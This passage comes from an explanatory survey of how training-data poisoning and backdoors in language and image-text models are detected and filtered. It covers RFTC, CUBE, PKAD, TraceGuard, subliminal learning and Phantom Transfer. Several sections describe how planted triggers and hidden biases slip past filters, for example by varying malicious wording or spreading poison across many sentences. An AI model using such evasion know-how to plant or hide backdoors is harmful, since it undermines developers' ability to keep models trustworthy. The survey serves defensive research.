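where N is the number of responses and n is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 responses, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0, and one that occurs once in each of 10 responses has a weight of 4.6 in those responses. A malicious sentence made of fairly distinctive words therefore pulls the responses that contain it together, while ordinary responses stay scattered.

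The team tested RFTC on two sets of Chinese–English translations and on CoQA, a set of questions and answers about short passages. The triggers were rare words, combinations of interjections or an unusual sentence structure. RFTC caught 95.9–99.8% of the poison in the nine main tests, with false positive rates that round to zero. The attack success rate fell from at least 80% to zero each time. ONION, set to flag any word whose removal lowered the perplexity, caught all the poison with rare-word triggers but also flagged 59–85% of the clean examples.

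Both stages were necessary when poison was rare. With 10,000 translations and a poison rate of 1%, the true and false positive rates were:

| Trigger | Reference filter alone | Clustering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% / 14.9% | 99.7% / 23.2% | 65.4% / 0% |
| Combinations of words | 100% / 14.7% | 67.8% / 23.5% | 98.7% / 0% |
| Syntax | 100% / 14.7% | 99.0% / 43.8% | 99.0% / 0% |

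The reference filter raises the poisoned share of the data from 1% to about 6%, because it passes on all 100 poisoned examples but only about 1,500 of the 9,900 clean ones. It also makes the clustering feasible, since clustering a full translation dataset needed more than the 256 GB of memory on the team's machine.

The full method's one poor result, 65.4%, is close to two-thirds. In two tests at a 2% poison rate, clustering alone caught 65.9% and 33.1% of the poison, close to two-thirds and one-third. The attacks with rare words and word combinations each used three malicious sentences, so k-means probably left the examples containing one or two of those sentences in the cluster that RFTC treats as clean. If so, spreading the same amount of poison across more malicious sentences would make each group of examples smaller and easier to miss.

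RFTC also removes data when there is no poison, because it keeps only one of the clusters it finds. On the unpoisoned datasets, it removed 4.7% and 0.04% of the translations and 9.4% of the CoQA examples. These losses are small because the reference filter had already accepted most of the data as clean.

RFTC's success depends mainly on the malicious outputs sharing their wording. In the tests, they were one to three fixed sentences. If the malicious text varied between responses, the poisoned examples could be as scattered as the clean ones. The stock refusals that a low-loss filter tends to remove would also form tight clusters, so RFTC could discard them too.

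The reference filter also suits translation better than open-ended tasks, because two good translations of a sentence share many word pairs, while two good suggestions for a holiday may share almost none. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the filter passed nearly everything on, the defender would be relying on clustering alone, which flagged 23–44% of the clean data at a 1% poison rate.

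### Clusters in a model's hidden states

Poisoned examples that share no wording may still form a cluster in the hidden states, or internal values, of a model trained on them. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) proposed CUBE, a filter for text datasets that, like activation clustering, trains a model on the suspect data and looks for such clusters. According to *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), CUBE finds them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that identifies dense regions separated by sparse ones. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance.

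Many tests of CUBE report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. With a recall of 100% and a precision of 15%, F1 is 0.26, whereas the ordinary average is 0.58. F1 also depends on the poison rate, because precision does. A detector that flags every example has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the poison rate, so its F1 is 0.33 when 20% of the data is poisoned but 0.04 when 2% is.

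*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested CUBE on four question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B and a poison rate of 10%. CUBE caught every poisoned example in all 12 tests, but its F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. These figures imply that it flagged between about 10% and 66% of the clean examples. In one test on CoQA, it must have removed about half of the dataset, which fits the fall in training time from 252 to 120 minutes. The attacks stopped working, but accuracy on WebQA fell from about 47% to 38%.

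The false alarms arose because the clean examples split into two clusters that lay far apart in a plot of the hidden states, as did the poisoned examples. A filter designed to keep one clean cluster can easily discard the other.

The same team's detector, GraCeFul, sorts the examples into two clusters by their gradients instead of their hidden states and removes the smaller cluster. Its F1 was between 0.93 and 1.00 in the same tests, and *GradSentry* still described it as the state of the art in 2026. It did less well when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it against their attacks, catching 34% to 100% of the poisoned examples and flagging 2–21% of the clean ones. They attribute the failures partly to its assumption of a single trigger, since two clusters may not capture several groups of poison.

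CUBE can also miss nearly all the poison. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that on short film reviews, with at most 3% of the data poisoned, CUBE lowered one attack's success rate only from 95.6% to 92.2%. Activation clustering has similar problems on text, although its developers reported no mistakes on film reviews. In *SEEP* (2024), He, Xu and colleagues tested it on four text datasets, mostly with 20% of the data poisoned. Activation clustering missed an average of 52–59% of the poison on three of them. On the fourth, a set of news items, it missed 99.9% of the poison and discarded a third of the clean examples, so it probably removed the wrong clusters.

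### Comparing texts with their labels before training

CUBE needs a model trained on the suspect data. *PKAD* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step by using a pretrained language model, Gemma-7B, as the reference model. The PKAD filter relies on ordinary backdoor poison having wrong labels. For example, if a football story contains a trigger and is labelled "world news", a model that has never learned the trigger still represents it much like other football stories.

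PKAD embeds every text and chooses the layer of the model in which the labelled classes are farthest apart. It then calculates a mismatch score for each example:

m = distance to its labelled class − distance to the nearest class

The distances account for how spread out each class is. If the football story lies 3 units from the sports class and 9 from the world-news class, its score is the difference, 6. A correctly labelled example usually scores 0, because its own class is the nearest.

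Some clean texts also lie closer to another class, so PKAD doesn't flag every mismatch. It provisionally treats texts with the highest scores as poisoned and those with zero scores as clean, and leaves the rest undecided. It then finds a straight boundary between the two provisional groups in the embeddings, uses it to reclassify the dataset, and repeats this with the enlarged poisoned group until nothing changes. This second stage relies on what the poisoned texts have in common, so it can find those whose mismatch was too small to stand out.

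The team compared PKAD with CUBE at a poison rate of 2% on AG News, a set of news items in four categories, and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. The F1 scores were:

| Trigger | CUBE, AG News | PKAD, AG News | CUBE, TREC | PKAD, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.87 | >0.99 | 0.00 | >0.99 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | >0.99 | 0.03 | >0.99 |
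| Style | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

After filtering with PKAD, no attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. CUBE left all four attacks on TREC as successful as before. TREC has only about 5,500 training questions, so a 2% poison rate gives roughly 110 poisoned examples, which may be too few to form a dense region of their own. By contrast, CUBE had perfect recall on Llama-2-7B, where the poison rate was five times as high.

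This comparison comes from the paper that introduced PKAD, and all the poison in it was mislabelled, which suits the method. The paper lists clean-label poison as a limitation. PKAD also needs a fixed set of classes, so it can't be applied directly to free-form responses, which have no list of alternatives to compare.

### Vulnerable code without a trigger

Poisoned code examples can lack both repeated wording and obvious mismatches. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied examples that pair a description of a programming task with Python code. The poisoned code performed the task but contained a security flaw. The descriptions had no trigger and were the same as those for the secure versions.

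Improta fine-tuned three models on about 1,200 examples, with poison rates from 0% to 20%, and applied spectral signatures and activation clustering. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that spectral signatures detected, followed by the false positive rate. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, so those in the table are estimated from its accuracy and recall.

| Poison rate | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
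|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – / 10% | – / 10% | – / 10% |
| 5% | 10% / 10% | 28% / 9% | 8% / 6% |
| 10% | 5% / 11% | 21% / 9% | 8% / 10% |
| 15% | 5% / 11% | 25% / 6% | 6% / 10% |
| 20% | 2% / 12% | 25% / 6% | 12% / 9% |

The detector did clearly better than chance only with CodeT5+, where it still missed about three-quarters of the poisoned examples. With CodeBERT, at poison rates of 10% and above, it flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones. CodeBERT also wrote much worse code than the other two models, and Improta suggests that its internal representations were less informative.

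The choice of embedding probably contributed to these failures. Improta computed spectral signatures from the output of the encoder, which processes the description, but the attack had altered only the code. Training on the vulnerable code could still have changed the encoder indirectly, which may be why CodeT5+ showed some signal. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this version of the method, but weaker evidence that no embedding of the code would work.

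Activation clustering was no more reliable. Improta tried two ways of compressing the embeddings and two clustering algorithms. The best F1 at a 20% poison rate was 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5, while flagging every example as poisoned would have scored 0.33. CodeBERT's scores were often near zero.

On data with no poison, the false positive rate depended heavily on the combination of methods. For CodeT5+, it was 61% with one combination and 1% with another, and for AST-T5 it reached 55%. A low false positive rate on clean data is not enough to choose a combination, since a detector that flags almost nothing will also have a low rate.

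Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known unsafe patterns, did better than both embedding methods. It found 58–62% of the poisoned examples and flagged 4–7% of the clean ones. When the data contained no poison, it flagged 7.6%. It examines the part the attacker changed, but it can only find flaws that match its rules.

### Ordinary exchanges in crowdsourced data

Embedding the altered part is not always enough either. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied poisoned examples meant to make a model reveal training questions that other people contributed. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset (about 2% poison) and tried to find the poisoned ones with three anomaly detectors and a language model judge.

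The detectors represent text in different ways. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and looks for texts that fit them poorly. DATE trains a language model to recognise artificial changes to text, and SIK converts ready-made embeddings into a form that makes isolated examples easier to find. Each flagged the 2% of examples with the most suspicious scores, so random flagging would have given a precision and recall of about 2%. The F1 scores were:

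| Detector | Prompt | Response | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SIK | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

The paper says that most configurations found no poison, but its results show this for five of the ten. The best configuration, CVDD on responses, had a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%, which means that about 38 of its 103 flags were correct and about 60 poisoned examples remained in the data. Its F1 of 0.378 is well above chance, at about ten times what flagging every example would achieve at this poison rate.

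An embedding check would probably not have stopped the attack. In another experiment, 50 poisoned examples were enough to make a model reveal 8.8% of its training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

The poisoned examples looked ordinary because each was a polite request for a mathematics question, followed by a real question. The questions came from the same dataset as the clean examples, and none was harmful, garbled or off-topic. The judge checked each pair for relevance, safety and privacy, among other things, and caught only 4% of the poisoned examples. There was little to flag in any single exchange, because the harm came from what the model learned from many of them.

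The poisoned responses did differ from the clean ones in posing problems rather than solving them, which may explain CVDD's partial success. Adding the prompt to the embedding lowered CVDD's F1 from 0.378 to 0.139, perhaps because a prompt-response pair containing a mathematics question looks normal whether the question is in the prompt or the response.

The requests were also repetitive, covering only five topics with about 20 examples each. However, Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running each detector, which probably left five distinct poisoned prompts. DATE's recall of 40% on prompts would then mean it found two of the five. Removing duplicates also removed most of the repetition that a search for tight clusters could have used. Furukawa and Oprea did not test a clustering filter such as RFTC, and it is unclear whether one would have separated these requests from harmless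 prompts that follow a template.

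## Choosing what to remove and combining the signals

When Furukawa and Oprea tested their anomaly detectors, each flagged 2% of the examples, the same as the poison rate. A defender rarely knows the poison rate but still has to decide how many of the most suspicious examples to remove, and a poor choice can make a good score useless.

### Four ways to set a threshold

Most filters turn scores into removals in one of four ways:

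| Rule | What the defender needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of trusted clean data | A clean sample that resembles the suspect data | Clean data of another kind scores above the threshold |
| Fixed share of the dataset | Confidence that less than this share is poisoned | The filter leaves poison behind, or removes clean data for nothing |
| Assumed poison rate | An estimate or upper limit | The estimate is wrong |
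| Gap in the scores | Poison that separates from the rest | The gap divides two kinds of clean data |

STRIP sets its threshold from trusted data. According to Abad and colleagues, researchers routinely assume that defenders have such data. A defender who removes everything that scores above 99% of a trusted sample should lose about 1% of the clean data, but this doesn't measure recall. The size of the sample limits how strict the threshold can be. Among 1,000 trusted examples, only 10 lie above the 99th percentile. Reaching 50% precision on the 10-million-document corpus would require a false positive rate of one in 42,000, and setting a threshold that strict would require a trusted sample of well over 42,000 examples.

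Removing a fixed share of examples is simpler, but it removes as much from an unpoisoned dataset as from a poisoned one. It also limits recall. If 20% of a dataset is poisoned, a filter that removes 5% can catch at most a quarter of the poisoned examples.

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE avoid that ceiling by removing 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples. But even knowing the exact poison rate isn't enough if the ranking is poor. In one *TraceGuard* test, half of an image-captioning dataset was poisoned, and removing exactly half of the examples caught 50.8% of the poison, compared with the 50% expected from random removal.

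Removing the examples beyond a gap in the scores doesn't require an estimate of how many are poisoned. Clustering filters work in a similar way. They fail when the poisoned examples don't form a cluster separate from the clean ones, or when the clean examples themselves split into separate clusters.

### Good rankings with useless thresholds

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that any of these rules will work. AUROC compares random pairs of one poisoned and one clean example, so it can be high even if the most suspicious examples are all clean. Suppose 10% of the clean examples score above every poisoned one and the other 90% score below. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold with a false positive rate of 5% catches no poison. When poison is rare, even a threshold that catches most of it can have very low precision.

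*TraceGuard* reports that for Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image search, the median poisoned example differed from the clean median on one statistic by 18 times the interquartile range of the clean values. Yet a threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean values caught only 5% of the poison, no better than chance. Probably most of the clean values were almost identical, which would make their interquartile range tiny, while a minority were as high as those of the poison. Another statistic caught all of this poison at the same false positive rate.

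The best statistic also varies from attack to attack, and poison can shift the same statistic in either direction. One measure of mismatch between images and text was much higher than normal for Shadowcast's poison and much lower than normal for MP-Nav's, although both attacks change how a model describes a chosen concept. A fixed threshold on this measure would catch 70% of the Shadowcast poison and none of the MP-Nav poison.

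### Six features

TraceGuard, published in September 2026, combines several statistics to get around this problem. It filters image-text datasets before training, using a ready-made CLIP model to produce the embeddings. Its developers reason that an attacker can make every poisoned example look plausible, but that the examples must still push the model in the same direction to have an effect. TraceGuard therefore looks for relationships among examples. For each one, it finds the 10 nearest images and the 10 nearest texts, then calculates six features:

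| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Average similarity of the example's text to the texts paired with the nearest images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | Average similarity of its image to the images paired with the nearest texts | Low |
| Support gap | How much similarity drops between one medium and the other, for the same neighbours | High |
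| Neighbour disagreement | Whether image neighbours and text neighbours lead to different parts of the dataset | High |
| Phrase frequency | Share of the dataset that contains the example's most common phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | Largest rise in image-to-text support after deleting one phrase | High |

Suppose a picture of a dog has an average similarity of 0.8 to its 10 nearest pictures, and its caption has an average similarity of 0.5 to their captions. The image-to-text support is then 0.5, and the support gap in that direction is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If deleting one phrase from the caption raises the support to 0.7, the erasure gain is 0.2.

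Neighbour disagreement follows two-step paths. One path goes from the example to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, and the other takes the steps in reverse order. If Pₓ and Pᵧ are tables of the weights for moving to image and text neighbours, the feature for example i is

‖(PₓPᵧ)ᵢ − (PᵧPₓ)ᵢ‖

where the subscript i selects the example's row. If the image belongs among dogs but the caption belongs among bananas, the paths end in different places and the value is large.

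The developers tested their theory by weakening five attacks without changing the number of poisoned examples. As the attacks got weaker, the poisoned examples moved closer to the clean ones on these features. This supports the theory, but the theory doesn't fully explain the results. For Text-Guided Backdoor, the features barely correlated with the estimated influence of each example on training, yet TraceGuard stopped the attack almost completely.

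### Agreement among rankings

The six features have different scales, so TraceGuard converts them into ranks. Averaging the ranks could hide a large signal in one feature, so it builds five separate rankings instead:

- the geometric mean of the two support ranks
- neighbour disagreement alone
- the higher of the ranks for erasure gain and phrase frequency
- the higher of the ranks for erasure gain and support gap
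- the highest of all six ranks

It then counts how many of these rankings place an example in their top 10%. The count runs from 0 to 5, and its average over the dataset is 0.5. TraceGuard chooses the ranking whose leading examples also do well in the others and considers cutoffs from 1% to 70% of the dataset. For each share p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count above the cutoff minus the average below it. Among cutoffs with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the highest value of

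p × (c − 2)

Multiplying by p favours larger sets, while subtracting 2 penalises sets that have grown by adding ordinary examples. An invented dataset shows the effect:

| Share above the cutoff | Average count above | Average count below | Contrast | p × (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 0.46 | 4.34 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.24 | 2.56 | 0.056 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.100 |

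TraceGuard would choose 5% here. Because the counts average only 0.5, a set with 30% of the dataset can't have a contrast above 1.7, so this formula should rarely select more than 20%.

The chosen set is provisional. TraceGuard looks for phrases that recur within it but are uncommon elsewhere, and can replace the set with all examples containing those phrases. It can also keep only a small group at the top if the feature values drop sharply below that group. It then removes the alternative with the greatest contrast, or the provisional set if no alternative qualifies.

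This last stage made a large difference in detecting some attacks. For MP-Nav, it raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%. Moving the cutoff along the original ranking couldn't have achieved both.

### Results over 19 attacks

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Recall was never below 90%, and the highest false positive rate was 16.2%. After filtering, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

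A much simpler filter, which removes pairs whose image and text have dissimilar CLIP embeddings, caught more than 93% of the poison from six attacks but at most 26% from each of the other 13. TraceGuard's advantage over this filter therefore comes mainly from catching poison whose images and captions match well. TraceGuard also did far better than the retested version of Huang and colleagues' neighbour-distance detector, though that comparison may not have been fair to their method.

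The developers trained models on five of the datasets to compare TraceGuard with simpler rules. The table gives attack success rates from one training run each:

| Attack | No filter | Fixed 5% removal | Average of six ranks | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.1% | 58.9% | 23.9% | 0.9% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.3% | 68.5% | 40.4% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 91.4% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 3.2% |
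| MP-Nav | 94.3% | 74.3% | 80.5% | 0.7% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Fixed removal left attack success between 59% and 100%, but the lack of an adaptive cutoff doesn't explain all of these failures. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, TraceGuard also removed 5% of the data, so the fixed rule removed the wrong examples rather than too few. The average-rank filter also failed, although it removed as many examples as TraceGuard in every case.

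The adaptive cutoff is useful when more of the data is poisoned. In a separate test with 20% of the data poisoned by BadCLIP++, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the dataset, including all the poisoned examples. Attack success fell from 99.2% to 4.0%, compared with 97.6% when a fixed 5% of the data was removed.

### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard removes data even from clean datasets. It removed 5% to 10% of three clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture. This is partly because it has no option to remove nothing. If no cutoff gives enough contrast, it removes the top 1%. Agreement among the rankings shows that an example has unusual relationships, but harmless examples can have them too.

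The filter can also miss an attack completely. When the developers varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard caught none of it at any of the four nonzero poison rates they tested below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. Rarity alone can't explain this, because TraceGuard caught every poisoned example in the main experiment, where the figures imply that only about 0.3% of the dataset was poisoned. The developers drew new samples of clean and poisoned examples for the later test, and this change in the surrounding data may have been enough to make a different group of examples rank highest.

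A higher poison rate doesn't always make detection easier either. Recall on Concept-Guided Backdoor was 100% at a poison rate of 10% but 3.4% at 20%, and at the higher rate the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. Removing exactly 20% of the examples using the same ranking would have cut the attack's success rate to 0.01%, so knowing the poison rate was more useful here than an adaptive rule.

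TraceGuard can also miss most of the poison from one attack when a dataset mixes several, because it ends up with only one suspicious set. In a dataset with equal amounts of poison from four attacks, it caught at least 90% of the poison from three of them and 0.7% from BadCLIP++. When BadCLIP++ shared the dataset with only a patch backdoor, TraceGuard caught 100% of the BadCLIP++ poison and 4.7% of the patch poison.

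Adaptive attacks had mixed results. Recall stayed at 100% for BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav when the wording of the poisoned text was varied. Altering the images as well cut recall on BadCLIP++ to 1% in some versions, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without a filter from 87% to below 10%, as the developers' theory predicts. Text-Guided Backdoor doesn't fit the theory. Varying the wording cut recall from 100% to 13%, but the attack's success rate without a filter was 34%, compared with 26% originally. With filtering, its success rate rose from 1.6% to 16%. The success rates varied a lot between training runs, but the drop in recall is clear.

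The choice of encoder may be the most serious limitation. The main results all use one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. The developers repeated the filtering with four other encoders and kept every other setting the same. Averaging their results over the 19 attacks gives:

| Encoder | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (main results) | 98.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% |
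| SigLIP Base | 28% |

All of these alternatives are reasonable choices, yet the failures are often total. Recall on MP-Nav was 0% with every alternative except OpenCLIP, where it was 100%, but the filter then also removed 53% of the clean examples in that dataset. The fixed settings may suit ViT-B/32 better than other encoders, so the headline figure probably overstates what TraceGuard would achieve on new attacks, even with the same encoder.

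Computation is a smaller obstacle. The team filtered about 590,000 examples in three to four hours. If the time grew in proportion to dataset size, computing embeddings and initial scores for the 400 million images in LAION-400M would take about six weeks on the same hardware. A developer could shorten this by dividing the work among more machines.

### The poison that remains

High recall doesn't ensure that an attack will fail. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons captions, yet the attack worked as well as before. To find out why, the developers trained models on several versions of the dataset:

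| Examples removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| TraceGuard's selection, including clean examples | 91.7% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard detected | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |
| Randomly chosen clean examples | 94.4% |

The missed 9% was enough to keep the attack almost fully effective. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences between 79% and 94% may be noise, but the drop to 1.6% is far too large to be noise.

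Which examples remain may matter as well as how many. Against the same attack, the simple similarity filter caught 93.7% of the poison and reduced attack success by 46 percentage points. VDC, a filter that uses a vision-language model to check whether images and text agree, caught 93.8% but did not reduce attack success.

Near-perfect recall was a better sign that filtering had worked. Recall was below 99% for only three of the 19 attacks, which included the only two that still succeeded more than 10% of the time after filtering, ToxicTextCLIP and TokenSwap. But these measurements are uncertain. After filtering, TokenSwap succeeded 39% of the time in the main comparison and 6% in the later control experiment. A defender would have even less information, since measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger or target.

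### The clean data that is lost

A false positive rate of 5% sounds modest if the losses are spread evenly, but they seldom are. The clean mixture that lost 20% of its examples contained equal numbers from four sources:

| Source | Share removed from the mixture |
|---|---|
| CC3M: captioned web images | 41.4% |
| CIRR: images and text for image search | 25.8% |
| COCO, training set: everyday scenes | 7.1% |
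| COCO, validation set: everyday scenes | 5.7% |

When TraceGuard filtered CC3M by itself, it removed only 5%. When mixed with COCO, the same images looked unusual beside the more uniform COCO scenes. A developer who pools several datasets before filtering could lose much of the source that adds the most variety. Filtering each source separately would reduce the problem, unless one of the sources is mostly poison.

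In CC3M, TraceGuard removed unusual examples more often than others. It removed 43% of the examples that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three features, compared with 3% of those that didn't rank there on any feature. BaDLoss also harmed rare classes, rejecting about half of their clean traffic signs.

There is less direct evidence about dialects and informal writing. *TraceGuard* reports losses by source, not by subject or language variety. Wu and colleagues measured a median perplexity under GPT-2 of 233 for clean tweets and 25 for clean exam questions, so a single high-perplexity cutoff for both would remove mostly tweets. Such a cutoff would probably also remove a disproportionate share of text in dialects that are rare in the reference model's training data, but measuring this would require clean text labelled by dialect.

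Average accuracy is a poor guide to these losses. After TraceGuard filtered the Shadowcast dataset, the model's score on ordinary tasks fell from 90% to 72%. Removing only the detected poison and keeping every clean example gave a score of 70%, so the drop apparently came from losing useful information in the poisoned examples rather than from losing clean data. Conversely, a filter could remove most of the examples of a rare subject without visibly changing an average score.

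### Official guidance and disclosure

Government guidance recommends filtering but doesn't specify a statistic or threshold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), the US standards institute's survey of attacks and defences, lists data sanitisation among the defences against poisoning and describes outlier detection in embeddings as effective for some image classifiers. It warns that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

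NIST also gives a theoretical reason for caution, citing research that shows that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data. TraceGuard's false alarms on clean datasets show this problem in practice. NIST recommends that researchers try to break their own defences and report the trade-offs between security and accuracy.

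*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, is more prescriptive. It tells organisations to run anomaly detection before training and to sanitise data before every training or fine-tuning run. It is optimistic about anomaly detection, presenting statistical deviation as a way to find and remove poison without mentioning poison that looks normal. Elsewhere, it calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and says no precise method can yet be prescribed. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

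Some of its advice is hard to reconcile with the experiments. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but extra clean data did not stop Souly and colleagues' backdoor. It also recommends training data that represents the full range of a topic, which can conflict with removing outliers.

The NSA guidance says that dataset curators and model developers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. But according to NIST, few developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) publish key details even about the sources of their training data. Without knowing the sources, outsiders can't estimate how much clean data a filter would remove or where that data would come from. Research offers limited help with filtering before training. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60%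 of published backdoor defences work on models after training, and that fewer than 5% work before training or combine several stages. They also found that papers often say too little about how a defence behaves when there is no attack, which is the situation most developers would expect.

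## Poisoned datasets in which no example stands out

Every filter described so far works only if at least some poisoned examples differ noticeably from clean ones. But a dataset can also be poisoned through a small difference repeated over thousands of examples, even if it is too small to notice in any one of them.

Suppose that poisoning raises an example's score by 0.05 standard deviations. A random poisoned example would then outrank a random clean one only 51.4% of the time, and a threshold with a false positive rate of 5% would catch only 5.5% of the poisoned examples, which makes the score useless for filtering. Yet the average score of 10,000 poisoned examples would differ from that of 10,000 clean ones by about 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A defender could be fairly sure that something was wrong with the dataset without being able to identify any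 of the poisoned examples.

### A trait the data never mentions

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, training data passes a trait from one language model to another without mentioning it. For example, a model with a preference for owls produced sequences of numbers, and a second model with the same starting weights acquired the preference after training on them. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who summarise this finding in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), found the effect in all ten kinds of data they tried, but its strength varied. With news summaries, a preference for whales carried over almost completely and a preference for giraffes not at all.

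The content of the text seems to matter little. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a 2026 study, training on paraphrased text raised a model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

But the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One model named wolves as its favourite animal 50% of the time when these instructions matched those used in training and 13–20% of the time when they didn't, compared with 9% before training.

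### Filters against Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning usually fails when the two models have different origins, but Phantom Transfer, the attack that hides a bias in short answers to everyday requests, works across model families. Draganov and colleagues tested it with four targets: the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. They asked each trained model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Over 32 training runs, the models named the target an average of 51% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on clean data.

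They first tried two filters on the text itself. One looks for words that are more frequent than in a reference dataset. The other is a language model that looks for suspicious themes and then flags the examples that match them. Each also had an informed version. The word filter could use a clean version of the same dataset, and the judge received a full description of the attack, including its target. The table shows the share of examples flagged:

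| Filter | Poison with an ordinary inserted trigger | Clean answers | Phantom Transfer | Phantom Transfer, informed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1–5.1% | 4.3–5.4% |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 7.8% | 0.1–1.2% | 1.4–5.8% |

The word filter flagged about the same share of the poison as of the clean data. The uninformed judge flagged less of the poison, but the comparison is rough because the judge chose new themes for each dataset.

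Draganov and colleagues then applied four embedding filters from earlier work, using a ready-made sentence encoder. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the filtered data. The random-removal column is a control in which they removed 10% of the examples at random.

| Target | Random removal | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest |
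|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% |
| UK | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% |

The trait survived every filter, at rates between 30% and 82%. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest did about as well on average as random removal. Activation clustering did slightly better on all four targets, with an average rate of 50%, compared with 60% for random removal. This may be a small real effect, perhaps because the method removed more data, but each figure comes from one training run and 50 questions. The model named the UK 46% of the time without any filter, and removing a random tenth of the data changed that figure by 10 points.

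### What a wholly poisoned dataset can test

These results are weaker evidence about embedding filters than they seem. Except where the researchers state otherwise, every example in the datasets was poisoned, so removing examples couldn't change the poison rate. The four embedding filters also flag examples that differ from the majority, and here the majority was poisoned. A method that could separate this poison from clean answers in a mixed dataset might still have failed this test.

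The word filter and the judge were tested more fairly, since they could use outside information about what clean or poisoned text looks like. Draganov and colleagues also gave a classifier such information by training it on labelled examples of clean data and all four kinds of poison. It put 40% of new examples in the right category, compared with 20% for guessing, so single examples do contain a little information about the target. When the team kept only the examples classified as clean, the average rate fell to 32%. The Stalin trait disappeared, but the UK trait stayed at 36%. A real defender would have no labelled examples of the poison to train on.

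One experiment mixed 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 poisoned ones, which taught the model to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting every answer with another model stopped this. The team doesn't report testing an embedding filter on this mixture.

The reported filters did not include perplexity either. The poisoned answers are short and fluent, so their perplexities probably overlap heavily with those of clean answers, but nobody has published the measurement. Adding clean data can weaken the attack, because its strength depended on the poison rate. Draganov and colleagues point out that the defender then needs a large amount of data known to be clean.

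### Looking inside the examples

A more direct approach is to estimate how much each example pushes the model towards the trait. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) did this for number sequences by comparing gradients. They tested three attribution methods on three models, with three animals per model.

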